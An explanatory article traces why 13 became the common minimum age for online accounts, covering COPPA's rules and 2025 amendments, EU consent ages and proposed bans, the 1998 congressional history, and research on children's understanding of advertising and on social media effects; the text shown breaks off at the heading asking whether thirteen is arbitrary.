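# Age thirteen as the internet's minimum age: its origins, its persistence and what AI services took from it

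## What the age-13 rule says and whom it binds

Thirteen is the youngest age at which most social networks, games, video sites and AI chatbots let a person open an account. The number comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a United States privacy law passed in 1998 and in force since April 2000. Under COPPA, a company that wants to collect personal data from children under 13 has to ask a parent first. Many companies chose to turn younger children away instead, and they applied the same age limit in countries whose own laws had never mentioned it. The European Union later made 13 the lowest age its members could choose for a similar rule, and AI companies adopted the same minimum when they opened chatbots to the public.

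COPPA is a law about data, but people often take it for a law about who may go online. This mistake confuses much of the argument over the right age, because a parent, a company lawyer and a legislator can all say "thirteen" and mean different rules.

### What COPPA requires

Congress wrote the Act, which defines a child as "an individual under the age of 13" (govinfo, *Children’s Online Privacy Protection*). The rest of the law depends on that definition. Congress left the detail to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, which wrote a regulation called the COPPA Rule.

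The Rule binds "operators", meaning businesses that run a website or online service and collect personal information through it. It does not cover most nonprofit organisations. Under the text in force in August 2026, reproduced in eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, an operator has duties if its service is directed to children or if it has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child.

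To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC considers factors such as its subject matter, animated characters, music, the age of the models in its pictures, where it advertises and who uses it. A cartoon game for seven-year-olds plainly qualifies, so its operator must treat every visitor as a child. A general-audience service, such as a social network or a search engine, does not become child-directed merely because its content is suitable for children, as the FTC (2025) confirmed when it last amended the Rule. But if part of such a service is aimed at children, the duties apply to that part.

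All other operators have duties only if they have actual knowledge that a user is under 13. An 11-year-old who enters her real date of birth gives the operator that knowledge. If she enters a date that makes her 19, the operator ordinarily doesn't know she is under 13, and COPPA does not require a general-audience operator to investigate. An operator that never asks for an age may not learn it. The actual-knowledge test is the weakest part of the law, and it explains much of what companies did later.

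The Rule defines a "mixed audience" service as one that is directed to children but does not have them as its main audience. Its operator may ask visitors their age and apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13. The question must be neutral, so the form cannot come pre-filled with an adult's birth year or nudge children to lie.

An operator covered by these duties must first post a notice of what it collects from children and why, and notify the parent directly. It must then obtain verifiable parental consent before it collects the child's data, which means getting a parent's permission by a method reasonably sure to reach the parent. The Rule lists acceptable methods: a signed form, a card payment that alerts the account holder, a call to trained staff, a check of the parent's identity document, or a set of questions too hard for a child of 12 or younger in the same household to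 answer. An operator that does not disclose the data to others may use an email or a text message if it follows up to confirm that a parent replied.

After consenting, a parent can ask to see the information the operator holds on the child, have it deleted and refuse further collection. The operator may then close the child's account. The operator may not make a game or prize conditional on the child giving more information than the activity needs, and it must keep the data secure.

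"Personal information" includes names, email addresses, photographs, voice recordings, precise location and the number in a cookie that lets a site recognise the same device over time. Almost any account involves some of these, so in practice an operator that knows a child is under 13 needs a parent's consent before giving the child an account. Some uses are exempt. For instance, an operator may use a child's email address without consent to answer a single question and then delete it, or use a cookie number only to keep its service running.

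**COPPA does not forbid a 12-year-old to use a service.** Under the law, she may read websites, and with a parent's consent she may hold an account on any service that will accept her. COPPA places no duty on children or parents, so a child who lies about her birthday may break the company's terms but does not break the law itself. The FTC's page for families, *The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA)*, describes the law's aim as keeping children under 13 from sharing personal information online without their parents' express approval.

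### What changed in 2025

The FTC began a review of the Rule in July 2019, received more than 175,000 comments, and published its amendments in April 2025. They took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them.

The amendments mainly concern what companies do with data they hold. Personal information now includes biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, voiceprints and face templates. Operators need separate consent before they pass a child's data to third parties, unless the service cannot work otherwise. They can no longer keep the data indefinitely, and they need a written retention policy and security programme. The FTC also defined mixed-audience services separately and accepted text messages as a way to obtain consent. It held back a proposal to let schools approve data collection in place of parents, because the Department of Education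 was planning changes to its own rules on student records.

The age stayed at 13 because the Act sets it, and the FTC can amend only the Rule.

In 2026 members of both chambers of Congress worked on replacing the Act's actual-knowledge test. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) described the two versions. COPPA 2.0, which the Senate approved, would add "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", so an operator could no longer rely on a false birth date when everything else indicated that the user was a child. The House bill would keep actual knowledge for smaller companies and hold large platforms responsible if they wilfully disregarded signs from which a reasonable person would know the user's age. In October 2026 the two chambers had still not agreed on a children's online safety package.

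### Four ages that people confuse

The age in COPPA determines when a company needs a parent's consent to use a child's data. The company needs that consent for a child under 13, but a young person aged 13 or over can agree alone. The European counterpart is the age of digital consent, from which a person in the EU or UK can agree alone to an online service's use of their data when the service relies on consent. Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets each member state set this age anywhere from 13 to 16.

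Consent is only one of several legal grounds on which European law lets companies use personal data. A company may argue instead that it needs the data to carry out its contract with the user. Bird & Bird's *Global Comparative Review*, a law firm's guide to children's rights online, notes that Article 8 does not require a parent's consent when the company uses another ground. COPPA does not give companies this choice of grounds.

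**The minimum account age** is the age a company's terms require for an account, whether or not a law requires it. Most large services set it at 13, but they could set it at 18, or at 12 with parental consent, without breaking COPPA. When a parent hears that a child is "not allowed" on an app, the reason is usually this rule, which the company can change.

**An access ban** is a law that forbids a service to give accounts to people below a set age, even with parental consent. Australia has one for social media at 16. France's parliament voted for one at 15, to start after the 2026 summer holidays, according to *Frankreich verbietet soziale Medien für unter 15-Jährige* by BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster. Greece's ban, also at 15, begins on 1 January 2027, according to BRF's *Griechenland*.

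A ban and a consent rule can set the same age but work quite differently. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana that began as a ban on social media for under-16s. In committee it became a requirement that platforms get a parent's consent before processing the data of under-16s. Parents could not have exempted a 15-year-old from the ban, but the amended bill lets them decide. Houchin later introduced a new bill to restore the ban.

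**The age of majority** is the age at which a person legally becomes an adult, 18 in most EU countries and most US states. It matters online mainly because people below it have limited power to make binding contracts, and terms of service are a contract. Article 8 of the GDPR expressly leaves national contract law unchanged. A 16-year-old may therefore be old enough to consent to the use of her data but too young to be fully bound by the service's terms.

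None of these ages has any effect unless the service has some idea how old its user is. Age assurance means any method of finding out, such as a stated birth date, a document check, or an estimate from a face or from behaviour. The FTC lets mixed-audience services rely on the simplest method, a neutral question about age, and in 2025 it declined to demand more, for lack of evidence on the costs and benefits. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has indicated in one case that it does not consider neutral age questions effective, according to Bird & Bird. Estimating age from a face raises a problem under COPPA, because a photograph of a child is personal information. In 2025 the FTC refused to add an exception that would let companies collect photographs to estimate age without first asking a parent.

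### Two children, three countries

Suppose a company runs a photo-sharing app for the general public. Its terms set the minimum account age at 13 everywhere, and in Europe it relies on consent to use personal data. An 11-year-old and a 14-year-old try to sign up, giving their true ages.

The law differs by country. In the United States the threshold is COPPA's 13. Belgium chose 13 as its age of digital consent in its 2018 data protection act. Germany has set no age of its own, so the GDPR's default applies, and that is 16. (A default is the rule or behaviour that applies when nobody makes a fresh choice.)

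| | The 11-year-old | The 14-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Law: the company must notify a parent and get verifiable consent before collecting her data. Terms: no account. | Law: COPPA does not apply. Terms: account allowed. |
| Belgium | Law: a parent must consent. Terms: no account. | Law: she can consent alone. Terms: account allowed. |
| Germany | Law: a parent must consent. Terms: no account. | Law: a parent must consent. Terms: account allowed. |

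In all three countries, the company's terms keep the 11-year-old out even if her parents agree, although each country's data law would let her in with their consent.

The same terms apply to the 14-year-old in both countries, but the law differs. In Germany the app's minimum age of 13 would admit her without involving her parents, although the law requires their consent. A company can add a parental step for German users or raise its minimum age there. It can also change its legal ground from consent to contract. Article 8 then no longer applies, but German contract law generally makes a 14-year-old's contract depend on a parent's approval unless it brings her only a legal advantage. In the United States no federal consent requirement applies to her, but some states have their own rules for teenagers.

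If the 11-year-old had claimed to be 14, the American company would have had no actual knowledge of her age, so COPPA's duties would not have applied. In Belgium, the app would have treated her as old enough to decide for herself.

These rules may change in Europe. Germany had no statutory age limit for social media in August 2026, though its family minister, Karin Prien, was calling for legislation, according to n-tv's *Prien* (2026). On 17 September the European Commission proposed an EU-wide Kids Act. According to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网, *欧盟拟出台社媒禁令，能管住孩子们的上网吗？*, 2026), the act would ban social media accounts for children under 13, allow a restricted "mini account" with a guardian's permission between 13 and 15, and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Parliament and the member states had yet to agree to it in October. If they do, the 14-year-old will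 need a guardian's permission in Belgium as well as in Germany. The 11-year-old's parents will no longer be able to consent, because the age-13 rule will ban younger children from social media in the EU, as many people believe it already does.

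## The 1998 record: what Congress was told and what it dropped

COPPA went through Congress in about three months, from a Senate bill in July 1998 to a law in October. The first Senate draft defined a child as someone under 16 but required a parent's consent only for children under 13, and the Senate never changed that age. It did drop a separate, weaker protection for teenagers. The 1998 documents therefore support only part of the common account, which is that the law's sponsors wanted to cover everyone under 16 and that companies and civil-liberties groups bargained them down to 13.

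### From a complaint to a proposal

The process began with an advocacy group, the Center for Media Education, and its president, Kathryn Montgomery. Montgomery (2010) told the Senate in *An Examination of Children's Privacy* that commercial sites had offered children prizes for personal information. The promoters of a Batman film asked children to prove themselves good citizens of Gotham by filling out a "census". In 1996 the group filed a complaint with the FTC, with help from lawyers at Georgetown University.

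The agency's staff answered on 15 July 1997 with a letter about KidsCom, a children's website named in the group's petition. In it the staff told website operators which ways of collecting children's data were likely to be deceptive or unfair. The FTC could act against such practices under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, its general authority over business conduct, but it was unsure how far that authority reached. In *Protection of Children's Privacy on the World Wide Web* (1998), the FTC's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, FTC chairman Robert Pitofsky gave this doubt as the main reason for asking Congress for a law.

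By then he also had survey data. In March 1998, 40 FTC staff members spent two weeks visiting more than 1,400 websites, 212 of them for children, and recorded what each site collected and disclosed. Of the children's sites, 89% collected personal information from children. Slightly more than half disclosed something about their practices, but only 23% told children to ask a parent first, and 7% said they would notify parents. Pitofsky reported that 1%, or about two sites, obtained a parent's permission before collecting anything.

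One of the worst examples was a site that asked children for their name, address, age and gender, whether anyone had given them stocks, savings bonds or mutual funds, and whether their parents owned any funds. Children who answered were apparently entered in a contest. The operator published the winners' full names and ages, along with their city, state and zip code.

Trade bodies had already promised to do better. The advertising industry's children's unit issued guidelines in April 1997, and the Direct Marketing Association and the Online Privacy Alliance later urged sites to notify parents and obtain their consent. The survey showed that most children's sites had done neither. It was useful to the FTC mainly because it weakened the argument that companies could regulate themselves.

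The survey was much weaker as evidence for a particular age. Most children's sites aimed at 8- to 11-year-olds, according to a magazine article that Pitofsky cited, while teenagers tended to visit the same sites as adults. A sample of children's sites could therefore show little about how companies treated 14-year-olds. The adult sites that teenagers reportedly used also disclosed less. Of the 674 general commercial sites surveyed, 92% collected personal information and only 14% gave any notice of what they did with it, compared with 54% of the children's sites.

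The FTC published these findings in a June 1998 report to Congress and asked for a law with two tiers. For children aged 12 and under, a site would need a parent's consent before it collected information that would let someone contact the child offline, and before it posted the child's information or passed it to others. If a site wanted only an email address, for example to enter the child in a contest, it could collect the address, notify the parents and let them remove it. For children over 12, telling parents what it was collecting and letting them have it deleted would be enough in every case.

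The FTC announced the two tiers without explaining why the boundary fell between 12 and 13. In September Pitofsky told senators that most young children lacked the knowledge or judgment to decide whether to give out personal information online. He presented this as the Commission's belief, cited no study for it, and did not say why children would have such judgment at 13.

The boundary may come partly from the statistics the agency was using. One survey cited in Pitofsky's testimony found more than 6 million children aged 12 and under online, nearly double the year before. The marketing researcher James McNeal estimated that children aged 4 to 12 spent $24.4 billion in 1997. Market researchers already used "12 and under" as a bracket, and an agency writing rules about marketing to children could easily have adopted it. However, McNeal used ages 2 to 14 when he estimated how much children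 influenced their parents' spending.

The FTC used the same age line that summer in its first internet privacy case, against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages and was one of the most popular sites on the web. The agency alleged that GeoCities had given its members' registration data to other companies, which sent solicitations the members had not agreed to receive. Thousands of those members were children. GeoCities settled before Congress voted on the age line, and agreed among other things to obtain parental consent before collecting identifying information from children aged 12 and under.

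### Three ages in one bill

Senators Richard Bryan, a Nevada Democrat, and John McCain, an Arizona Republican, introduced their bill, S. 2326, on 17 July 1998. The U.S. Senate's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998* (1998) contains three different ages.

The first age limit is in the definitions, where a child is "an individual under the age of 16". The second is in the list of duties, where the operator of a children's site must obtain verifiable parental consent for children under 13. The third is in the next clause, where the operator must make reasonable efforts to notify the parents of children "over the age of 12 and under the age of 17", and give them an opportunity to prevent or curtail the collection or use of data.

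The last of these ages conflicts with the first. The clause on teenagers appears to include 16-year-olds, but it applies only to "children", and the bill's own definition of a child excludes them. Read strictly, the second tier covers those aged 13, 14 and 15, and the words "under the age of 17" add nobody. The drafters may have meant to include 16-year-olds and written the definition wrongly, or they may have changed one number and forgotten to change the other. Either way, they did not set the upper limit very carefully.

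The lower limit did not shift in this way. The FTC's June proposal required parental consent for children "12 and under" and set a lighter rule for those "over 12", and the senators adopted both, including the phrase "over 12". An FTC commissioner told a congressional subcommittee soon afterwards that the new bill was "fully compatible" with the agency's recommendations. The consent age in the Senate bill came from the FTC, and senators did not have to bargain it down from 16.

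The under-16 definition still mattered because several other parts of the bill depended on it. The bill let parents ask to see the information a site held on any child under 16 and refuse further use of it. The definition also determined which sites had duties. A site counted as "directed to children" if its operator targeted children or knowingly collected information from them, and one child-directed part brought the whole site under the bill. Because 15-year-olds counted as children, the bill could have covered music, sports and many other sites that younger children rarely visited.

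If a 14-year-old registered with a band's fan site aimed at teenagers, the July bill would have let the operator take her details without asking anyone. The operator would then have had to make a reasonable effort to tell her parents and let them stop it. Under the Act that Congress passed, the operator had no obligation to her parents.

### The hearing and the fortnight after it

The Senate's communications subcommittee held its hearing on the bill on 23 September. That day the FTC told the press that the bill would require consent from the parents of children aged 12 and under. Pitofsky strongly supported the bill. He said the collection of children's data was troubling, but that there was "little evidence directly linking" it to the dangers the public feared most, such as adults approaching children in chat rooms.

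Deirdre Mulligan, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, asked the subcommittee to lower the age in the bill from 16 to 13. The purpose was to "ensure children's First Amendment rights to access information are protected", as quoted in *Implementation of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2010) by the Center for Democracy & Technology, Progress & Freedom Foundation and Electronic Frontier Foundation. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts have held that it also gives minors, especially older ones, a right to receive information.

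Her objection still applied even though the bill did not require a 15-year-old to get anyone's permission, because notice to parents could deter some teenagers as effectively as a consent form. If a 15-year-old registered with a site about contraception, or one for children whose parents hit them, the operator would have had to try to inform the parents, who could then ask to see what it had collected.

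The 2010 comments go further and use her testimony to argue that Congress's choice of 13 "was not arbitrary". In *COPPA 2.0*, an earlier Progress & Freedom Foundation paper, Szoka and Thierer (2009) also cite Mulligan and write that Congress struck the teenage tier after she and others identified likely constitutional and practical problems. The two accounts are not independent, because Szoka and Thierer also signed the 2010 comments, Mulligan's former employer co-wrote those comments, and both documents argue against extending COPPA to teenagers.

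Their explanation is still plausible for what Congress removed, but it explains much less about why the age of thirteen stayed. A choice is arbitrary, in the sense used here, if the reasons available at the time would have supported other values equally well. The access argument gets stronger with age, from nine to thirteen to sixteen. It gives a reason to keep parental control away from older teenagers, but it doesn't explain why the line should be at thirteen. It also cannot explain where the consent line came from, because the FTC had proposed that line three months before Mulligan testified.

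The groups' other argument, about enforcement, gives a little more support to a line near 13. Sites for younger children are easy to recognise by their language and pictures, while teenagers like many of the same things as adults, so a regulator would struggle to decide which sites were "directed to" 15-year-olds. That is a good reason to set the limit somewhere around the end of primary school, but it supports 12 or 14 almost as well as 13.

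Companies had their own reasons to want the teenage tier gone. By Pitofsky's figures, almost 16 million Americans under 18 were online, of whom more than 6 million were 12 or under and a little under 10 million were teenagers. Having to find the parents of 13- to 15-year-olds as well would have cost companies far more than a duty that stopped at 12. For younger children, the main trade groups had already recommended parental consent in their own guidelines, so a law requiring it would add little to what they had endorsed.

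The Senate Commerce Committee had the bill on its agenda for 1 October (Webster, 1998, *Internet bills occupy US congress today*) and approved it by voice vote that week. Mulligan was still objecting to the under-16 definition on 23 September, so that definition and the teenage tier probably disappeared in the fortnight between the hearing and Bryan's next statement on the bill.

### What Bryan told the Senate

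Bryan made that statement on 7 October, and the Congressional Record (1998) prints it in full. The senators had already attached the privacy measure to a bill about internet taxes. Much of that morning's debate on children and the internet was about pornography, and it ended with a vote of 98 to 1 for an amendment to restrict minors' access to it. The privacy text needed only a small correction to its starting date, which the Senate accepted without a vote in a batch of agreed amendments. Bryan's explanation is printed beside the correction.

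He said the committee had run out of time to file a report, the document that normally explains a bill to the rest of the chamber, so he was offering a summary instead. He credited a "remarkable consensus" to revisions that the sponsors had worked out with the marketing and online industries, the FTC, privacy groups and First Amendment organisations. He did not say, in his remarks or in the summary, which of them had asked for which change.

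The summary has one sentence on the age: "The amendment applies to information collected from children under the age of 13." Bryan gave no reason for 13, and he did not mention that the July bill had used 16 or that it had contained a rule for teenagers.

The nearest he came was to say that the measure preserved "children's access to information in this rich and valuable medium". Some of the other revisions fit that aim. The July bill had no exceptions to the consent rule, but the October text added the exemption for answering a child's single question, and another for sending a child an online magazine she had asked for, as long as the site notified her parents and let them stop it. It also narrowed the duties of general-audience sites to roughly what they are today, so that having one area for children no longer made the whole site a children's site. The civil-liberties groups and the companies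 both had reason to like these changes, so it is hard to tell whose argument had the most influence.

Bryan ended with a list of supporters that included Disney, AOL, Time Warner, Viacom and the main advertising and direct-marketing associations. The list also included the FTC, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the Center for Media Education, the Center for Democracy & Technology and GeoCities, which had settled a few weeks earlier. GeoCities had already agreed to ask the parents of under-13s for consent, so it had an obvious interest in a law that made its competitors do the same.

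| 1998 | Who needs a parent's consent | What parents of older children get |
|---|---|---|
| FTC proposal, June | 12 and under | Over 12: notice, and removal of data on request |
| S. 2326, 17 July | Under 13 | 13 to 15: notice, a chance to stop collection or use, and access to the data |
| Bryan's amendment, 7 October | Under 13 | Nothing |

Congress passed the measure as part of the omnibus spending act for the 1999 budget year rather than the tax bill, according to a Congressional Research Service report carried by International Information Programs. Members who voted for the spending act were not expressing a view on whether 13 was the right age. The printed record of the September hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 2326, Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998* (2000), came out two years after the law. Congress scheduled one review of the Act, telling the FTC to examine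 how it was working within five years of its taking effect and report back.

### What the participants remembered

The story of a retreat from 16 to 13 comes largely from participants speaking long afterwards. Julie Jargon interviewed three of them for *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood*, a Wall Street Journal article written about twenty years after the law.

Edward Markey, a Democratic member of the House in 1998 and later a senator, had tried to put general privacy rights into the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and turned to children's privacy when opponents removed them. According to Jargon, his first children's bill defined a child as someone under 16, and e-commerce companies objected to losing a lucrative market. "It was too young and I knew it was too young then," he told her of the final age, 13. "It was the best I could do."

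Jargon does not quote the House bill or give its bill number. Its definition may have worked like the Senate's, requiring consent only under 13 and something weaker above that age. Or Markey may have wanted consent for everyone under 16, in which case the common account is true only of the House bill. His memory of the age in the bill is credible, since the Senate draft had the same one, but his memory of how the bill used it is harder to rely on without the text. When he spoke to Jargon, he was also sponsoring a bill to extend the law's protection to those aged 13 to 15, so he had a reason to stress that 13 had been a concession.

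Montgomery's recollections help explain why a group that had started the campaign accepted dropping teenagers from the bill. She told Jargon that civil-liberties groups feared a consent rule would keep teenagers from information about birth control and abortion, or from help if they were being abused at home, and that she shared those concerns. She described it as a rare case in which the interests of industry and the concerns of civil-liberties groups coincided. The list of supporters, which includes both, is consistent with her account.

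In her 2010 testimony, however, she gave the Senate a different reason for the age. She said Congress had limited the law to children under 13 because decades of research had documented younger children's vulnerability to advertising. Both reasons can be true if one explains the consent line and the other explains the removal of the teenage tier. But the FTC did not rely on that research when it announced its two tiers in June 1998, and Bryan did not mention it in October. In the same testimony, Montgomery complained that adolescents had no comparable protection and asked for some. Twelve years earlier, her group had backed the version of the bill that removed the teenage tier.

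The third witness, Lee Peeler, was closest to the drafting. He was an associate director at the FTC who helped write the law, and the agency's press releases of June and September 1998 list him as a staff contact. He remembered an "age debate", which the bill's broad bipartisan support outweighed, so there was evidently some argument even if little of it reached the floor. He traced the age to a rule of thumb that regulators in the United States and elsewhere had used for marketing to children since the 1970s, and said that research on how children understand advertising supported it.

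Of the explanations offered, only his accounts for a cutoff that was already in place in June 1998, before any bill or hearing. But he recalled the rule of thumb as "under 12", which would have set the consent age at 12. The FTC's proposal, the GeoCities settlement and the Senate bill all protected 12-year-olds as well.

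## What research on children says about thirteen

Peeler told Jargon that research supported the old "under 12" rule of thumb by showing that children aged 8 to 12 could tell advertising from other content. But if children can already do this at 8, the research suggests ending the protection at 8 rather than 12.

Psychologists had studied the question since the early 1970s, and the FTC knew their work well. The psychologists found large changes at about 5 and about 8, and slow improvement after that. Later researchers measured reasoning, self-control and the effects of social media, and found no sudden change at 13 either.

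### How children understand advertising

The American Psychological Association's *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children* (Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues, 2004) reviewed research on how children understand advertising. To understand a television commercial, a child has to tell it apart from the programme around it and recognise that its makers are trying to persuade her. Most children can tell the two apart by 4 or 5, though often only because commercials are shorter or funnier. Most do not recognise the attempt to persuade before 7 or 8. Even then, they tend to know that a company wants to sell something without concluding that its claims may be biased.

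These ages are averages, and children vary a good deal around them. Ward and Wackman interviewed children aged 5 to 12 in 1973 and sorted them by a separate measure of cognitive level instead of by age. The lowest level included 53% of the 5- and 6-year-olds and 41% of the 7- and 8-year-olds. Children at that level usually could not take the advertiser's point of view.

The answer also depends on the test. In one experiment, researchers showed children aged 3 to 6 a commercial and asked them to point to the picture of what it was meant to get them to do. About 80% chose a mother and child buying cereal over a child watching television. Other researchers could not replicate the result. In 1977, Ward and colleagues used a much stricter test, counting children as fully understanding advertising only if they could explain the advertiser's financial interest in words. 4% of children aged 5 to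 6 passed, as did 15% of those aged 8 to 9 and 38% of those aged 11 to 12. In *Children and television advertising*, a 1994 review for the Swedish Consumer Agency, Bjurström judged these figures reasonable and concluded that children reach a fuller understanding only after 12.

This is the advertising research's best support for an age near 13, and it is fairly weak. Most of the oldest children still failed the test, so the figures cannot show whether the majority would pass at 13, 14 or 16. Six years after COPPA, Wilcox and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to establish the age at which children stop being especially vulnerable to commercials. The studies give legislators good reason to treat children under 8 as unable to judge advertising. Above 8, the right age depends on how much understanding the law should require, which an experiment cannot settle.

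### The rule the FTC abandoned

The FTC tried to turn this research into law in 1978. Westen, who ran the proceeding, describes it in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*. The agency proposed to ban all television advertising to children too young to understand what a commercial was for. For older children, roughly 8 to 11, it would have banned only commercials for the sugary foods that did most harm to teeth. Makers of other sugary products would have had to pay for health messages.

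"Too young" at first meant under 8. By the staff's final report in 1981 it meant 6 and younger, according to *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, a 2004 retrospective by Beales, who was then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau. That was about half the age the FTC later proposed for online privacy.

The staff concluded that young children could not evaluate advertising, but recommended dropping the rule anyway. Politics had turned against the rule. Industry opponents had raised $16 million, about a quarter of the agency's budget, and in 1980 Congress briefly let the FTC's funding lapse and barred it from using unfairness as the basis for the rule. The rule was also hard to target, because young children watched the same programmes as everyone else. A ban covering programmes where children aged 2 to 6 made up at least 30% of the audience would have affected one network programme,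 *Captain Kangaroo*. A 20% threshold would have covered 24 programmes, mostly on weekend mornings, when young children did only 13% of their viewing. Up to four-fifths of the audience for those programmes could have been old enough not to need the ban.

The FTC had a well-supported age but no way to apply it. Decades later, Westen still believed that the commercials deceived young children, while Beales thought the proposal was a serious overreach. They agree about the audience problem, so that point is more credible than either man's view of the politics.

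### "Under 12" and "12 and under"

The advertising rules that survived mostly used a higher age. The industry's own children's unit wrote its guidelines for advertising to children under 12. After Congress passed a law on premium-rate telephone calls in 1992, the FTC banned advertising such services to children under 12, except educational ones, and required advertisements aimed at 12- to 17-year-olds to say that callers needed a parent's permission. Like the FTC's 1998 privacy proposal, that rule was strict for children and lighter for teenagers, but its dividing age was a year lower.

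Sweden also chose 12 as the age limit when it banned television commercials aimed at children. In its foreword to Bjurström's review, the Swedish consumer board said it did not want to suggest that research findings were crucial to the decision, and called advertising to children "a question of ethics and morality".

The number may come more from audience measurement than from psychology. Westen's viewing figures cover children aged 2 to 11, and in 2010 Montgomery was still quoting figures for the same bracket from the audience research company Nielsen. When an industry counts children that way, a rule for "children under 12" is easy to write and check. This is an inference, but it would explain why the convention is four years above the age at which most children understand what a commercial is for.

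In the United States, the Children's Television Act of 1990 limited advertising time in children's programmes. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Act, applies the limit to programmes made for children aged 12 and under. The Act's other main requirement is that stations serve children's educational needs, and for that the FCC counts children aged 16 and under. So by 1998 a regulator could find precedents for ending protection at 12, 13 or 17. The FTC's privacy proposal used 13, as the advertising-time rule did.

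### Reasoning and self-control

Advertising is only one test of judgement, and Icenogle and colleagues (2019) gave a wider set to 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. According to *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*, a review article, they found that adolescents reach adult levels of cognitive ability at about 16, but that impulse control, planning for the future and resistance to pressure from friends keep developing into the twenties. An earlier study of more than 900 people in the same age range found the same gap.

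The spread of countries makes the result more useful here, since companies applied an American age around the world. But the researchers compared people of different ages at one time instead of following them as they grew up. Adult performance is also a demanding standard, because the law lets people do many things before they reason as well as adults.

The findings would support different minimum ages for two kinds of decision, and neither age is 13. At 16, a teenager weighing a clear question alone may do it as well as an adult. A teenager who has to agree to a company's terms to join her friends' group chat is deciding under social pressure, and the ability to resist such pressure matures later. Signing up for an app is often closer to the second case.

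Averages also hide large differences between children of the same age. In *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* (2022), researchers followed 141 children from ages 11–14 to 14–18 and tried to predict each child's age from tests of self-control, risk-taking and reading emotions. Their estimates came within about 10 months. That is good for a psychological test, but children of 12 and a half and 13 and a half can still easily have the same scores.

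Physical maturity does not give a better cutoff than age. In that study, boys in advanced puberty scored lower than other boys their age, with weaker self-control and more risk-taking. *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence*, by other researchers, measured maturity from bone development and found that more mature adolescents had better working memory and faster processing than others their age. Age is a crude measure of any one child, but it is easy to state, and nobody has shown that a physical measure would be fairer.

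### Social media and life satisfaction

Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022), in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, asked whether social media affects children more at some ages than others, a question closer to the modern argument. They used two British surveys of 84,011 people aged 10 to 80. Their main analysis covered 17,409 people aged 10 to 21 who had answered the same questions up to seven times, a year apart.

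Participants reported how long they spent interacting with friends on social media on a typical weekday, on a five-step scale from none to seven hours or more. They also rated their satisfaction with life on a seven-point scale. The researchers then looked at how far each person departed from their own usual levels, testing, for example, whether a girl who used social media more than she normally did at 12 was less satisfied than expected at 13.

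The table gives the expected change in life satisfaction, in points, a year after a person moves one step up the scale of use. Bold marks the estimates that the researchers could distinguish from zero.

| Age | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| 11 | **−0.11** | −0.05 |
| 12 | **−0.14** | 0.02 |
| 13 | **−0.08** | −0.05 |
| 14 | −0.04 | **−0.10** |
| 15 | 0.01 | **−0.18** |
| 16 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
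| 19 | **−0.16** | **−0.16** |

None of the estimates for 17, 18 and 20 differed reliably from zero. The researchers suggested that puberty might explain the earlier period, since girls reach it sooner, and that leaving home might explain the later one. They had no data on either and called both ideas speculative.

Read literally, the table would be hard to turn into a law with one age. A limit of 13 keeps girls off social media for two of their three sensitive years, then admits them in the third. It admits boys a year before their sensitive years begin. A limit of 16 would keep both off social media through these years, but it would not cover the sensitive year at 19.

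There are good reasons not to read it literally. The effects are small. At 12, the worst of the early years for girls, a step up from "less than an hour" to "1–3 hours" goes with a fall of about a seventh of a point. The ages at the edges of each period are also uncertain. The estimate for girls is −0.08 at 13 and −0.04 at 14, and the margins of error overlap so much that the two ages may not differ. Orben and colleagues had strong statistical evidence that the link varies with age and sex, but much weaker evidence for exactly where it starts and stops. They also relied on people's own estimates of their use between 2011 and 2018, and for most of those years the survey asked the younger adolescents about "Bebo, Facebook or MySpace". The link can be read as cause and effect only if nothing else that changed during those years, such as trouble at school, affected both use and mood.

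*Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski, 2019) described the effects as "small at best" and dependent on the method of analysis. Younger adolescents have also been studied less. *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents' Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions* (2024) noted that fewer than a third of the relevant earlier studies had looked only at early adolescence, the years in which the 13th birthday falls.

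### Understanding what a company does with data

None of this research measures what COPPA regulates. A child who agrees to give a company her data needs to know that the company is collecting it, which is hard when she can't see it happening. She also needs some idea of what the company can infer from the data or share with others, and what might result years later.

Research on television advertising is only a limited guide to how children understand advertising online. Wilcox and colleagues wrote in 2004 that psychologists knew almost nothing about how children dealt with advertising on the internet. They described a game on Barbie's website in which a girl chose the clothes and activities she liked and the site then "suggested" a doll who would make a good friend for her. A girl who could easily spot a commercial break might not see that her answers were market research and the suggestion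 was an advertisement. Later tests found that most 6-year-olds missed advertisements on web pages, although children of that age recognise them on television.

The FTC had even less evidence in 1998. The figures it gave the Senate to show why parents should be involved came from a survey of parents. Of those whose children used the internet, 97% thought websites should not sell or rent children's information, and 72% objected to a site asking for a child's name and address even for its own use. The survey is good evidence that parents wanted control, but it cannot show at what age children can manage without it.

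Montgomery argued in 2010 that children and teenagers could not be expected to understand how marketers covertly collected and analysed their data, but she did not cite a test of children at different ages. She also pointed to surveys in which most adults did not read privacy policies and could not easily understand them. This is a problem for any age of consent, because it suggests that people may not understand what they are agreeing to at any age. A minimum age can bring a parent into the decision, but the parent may not understand the policy either.

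### Is thirteen arbitrary?

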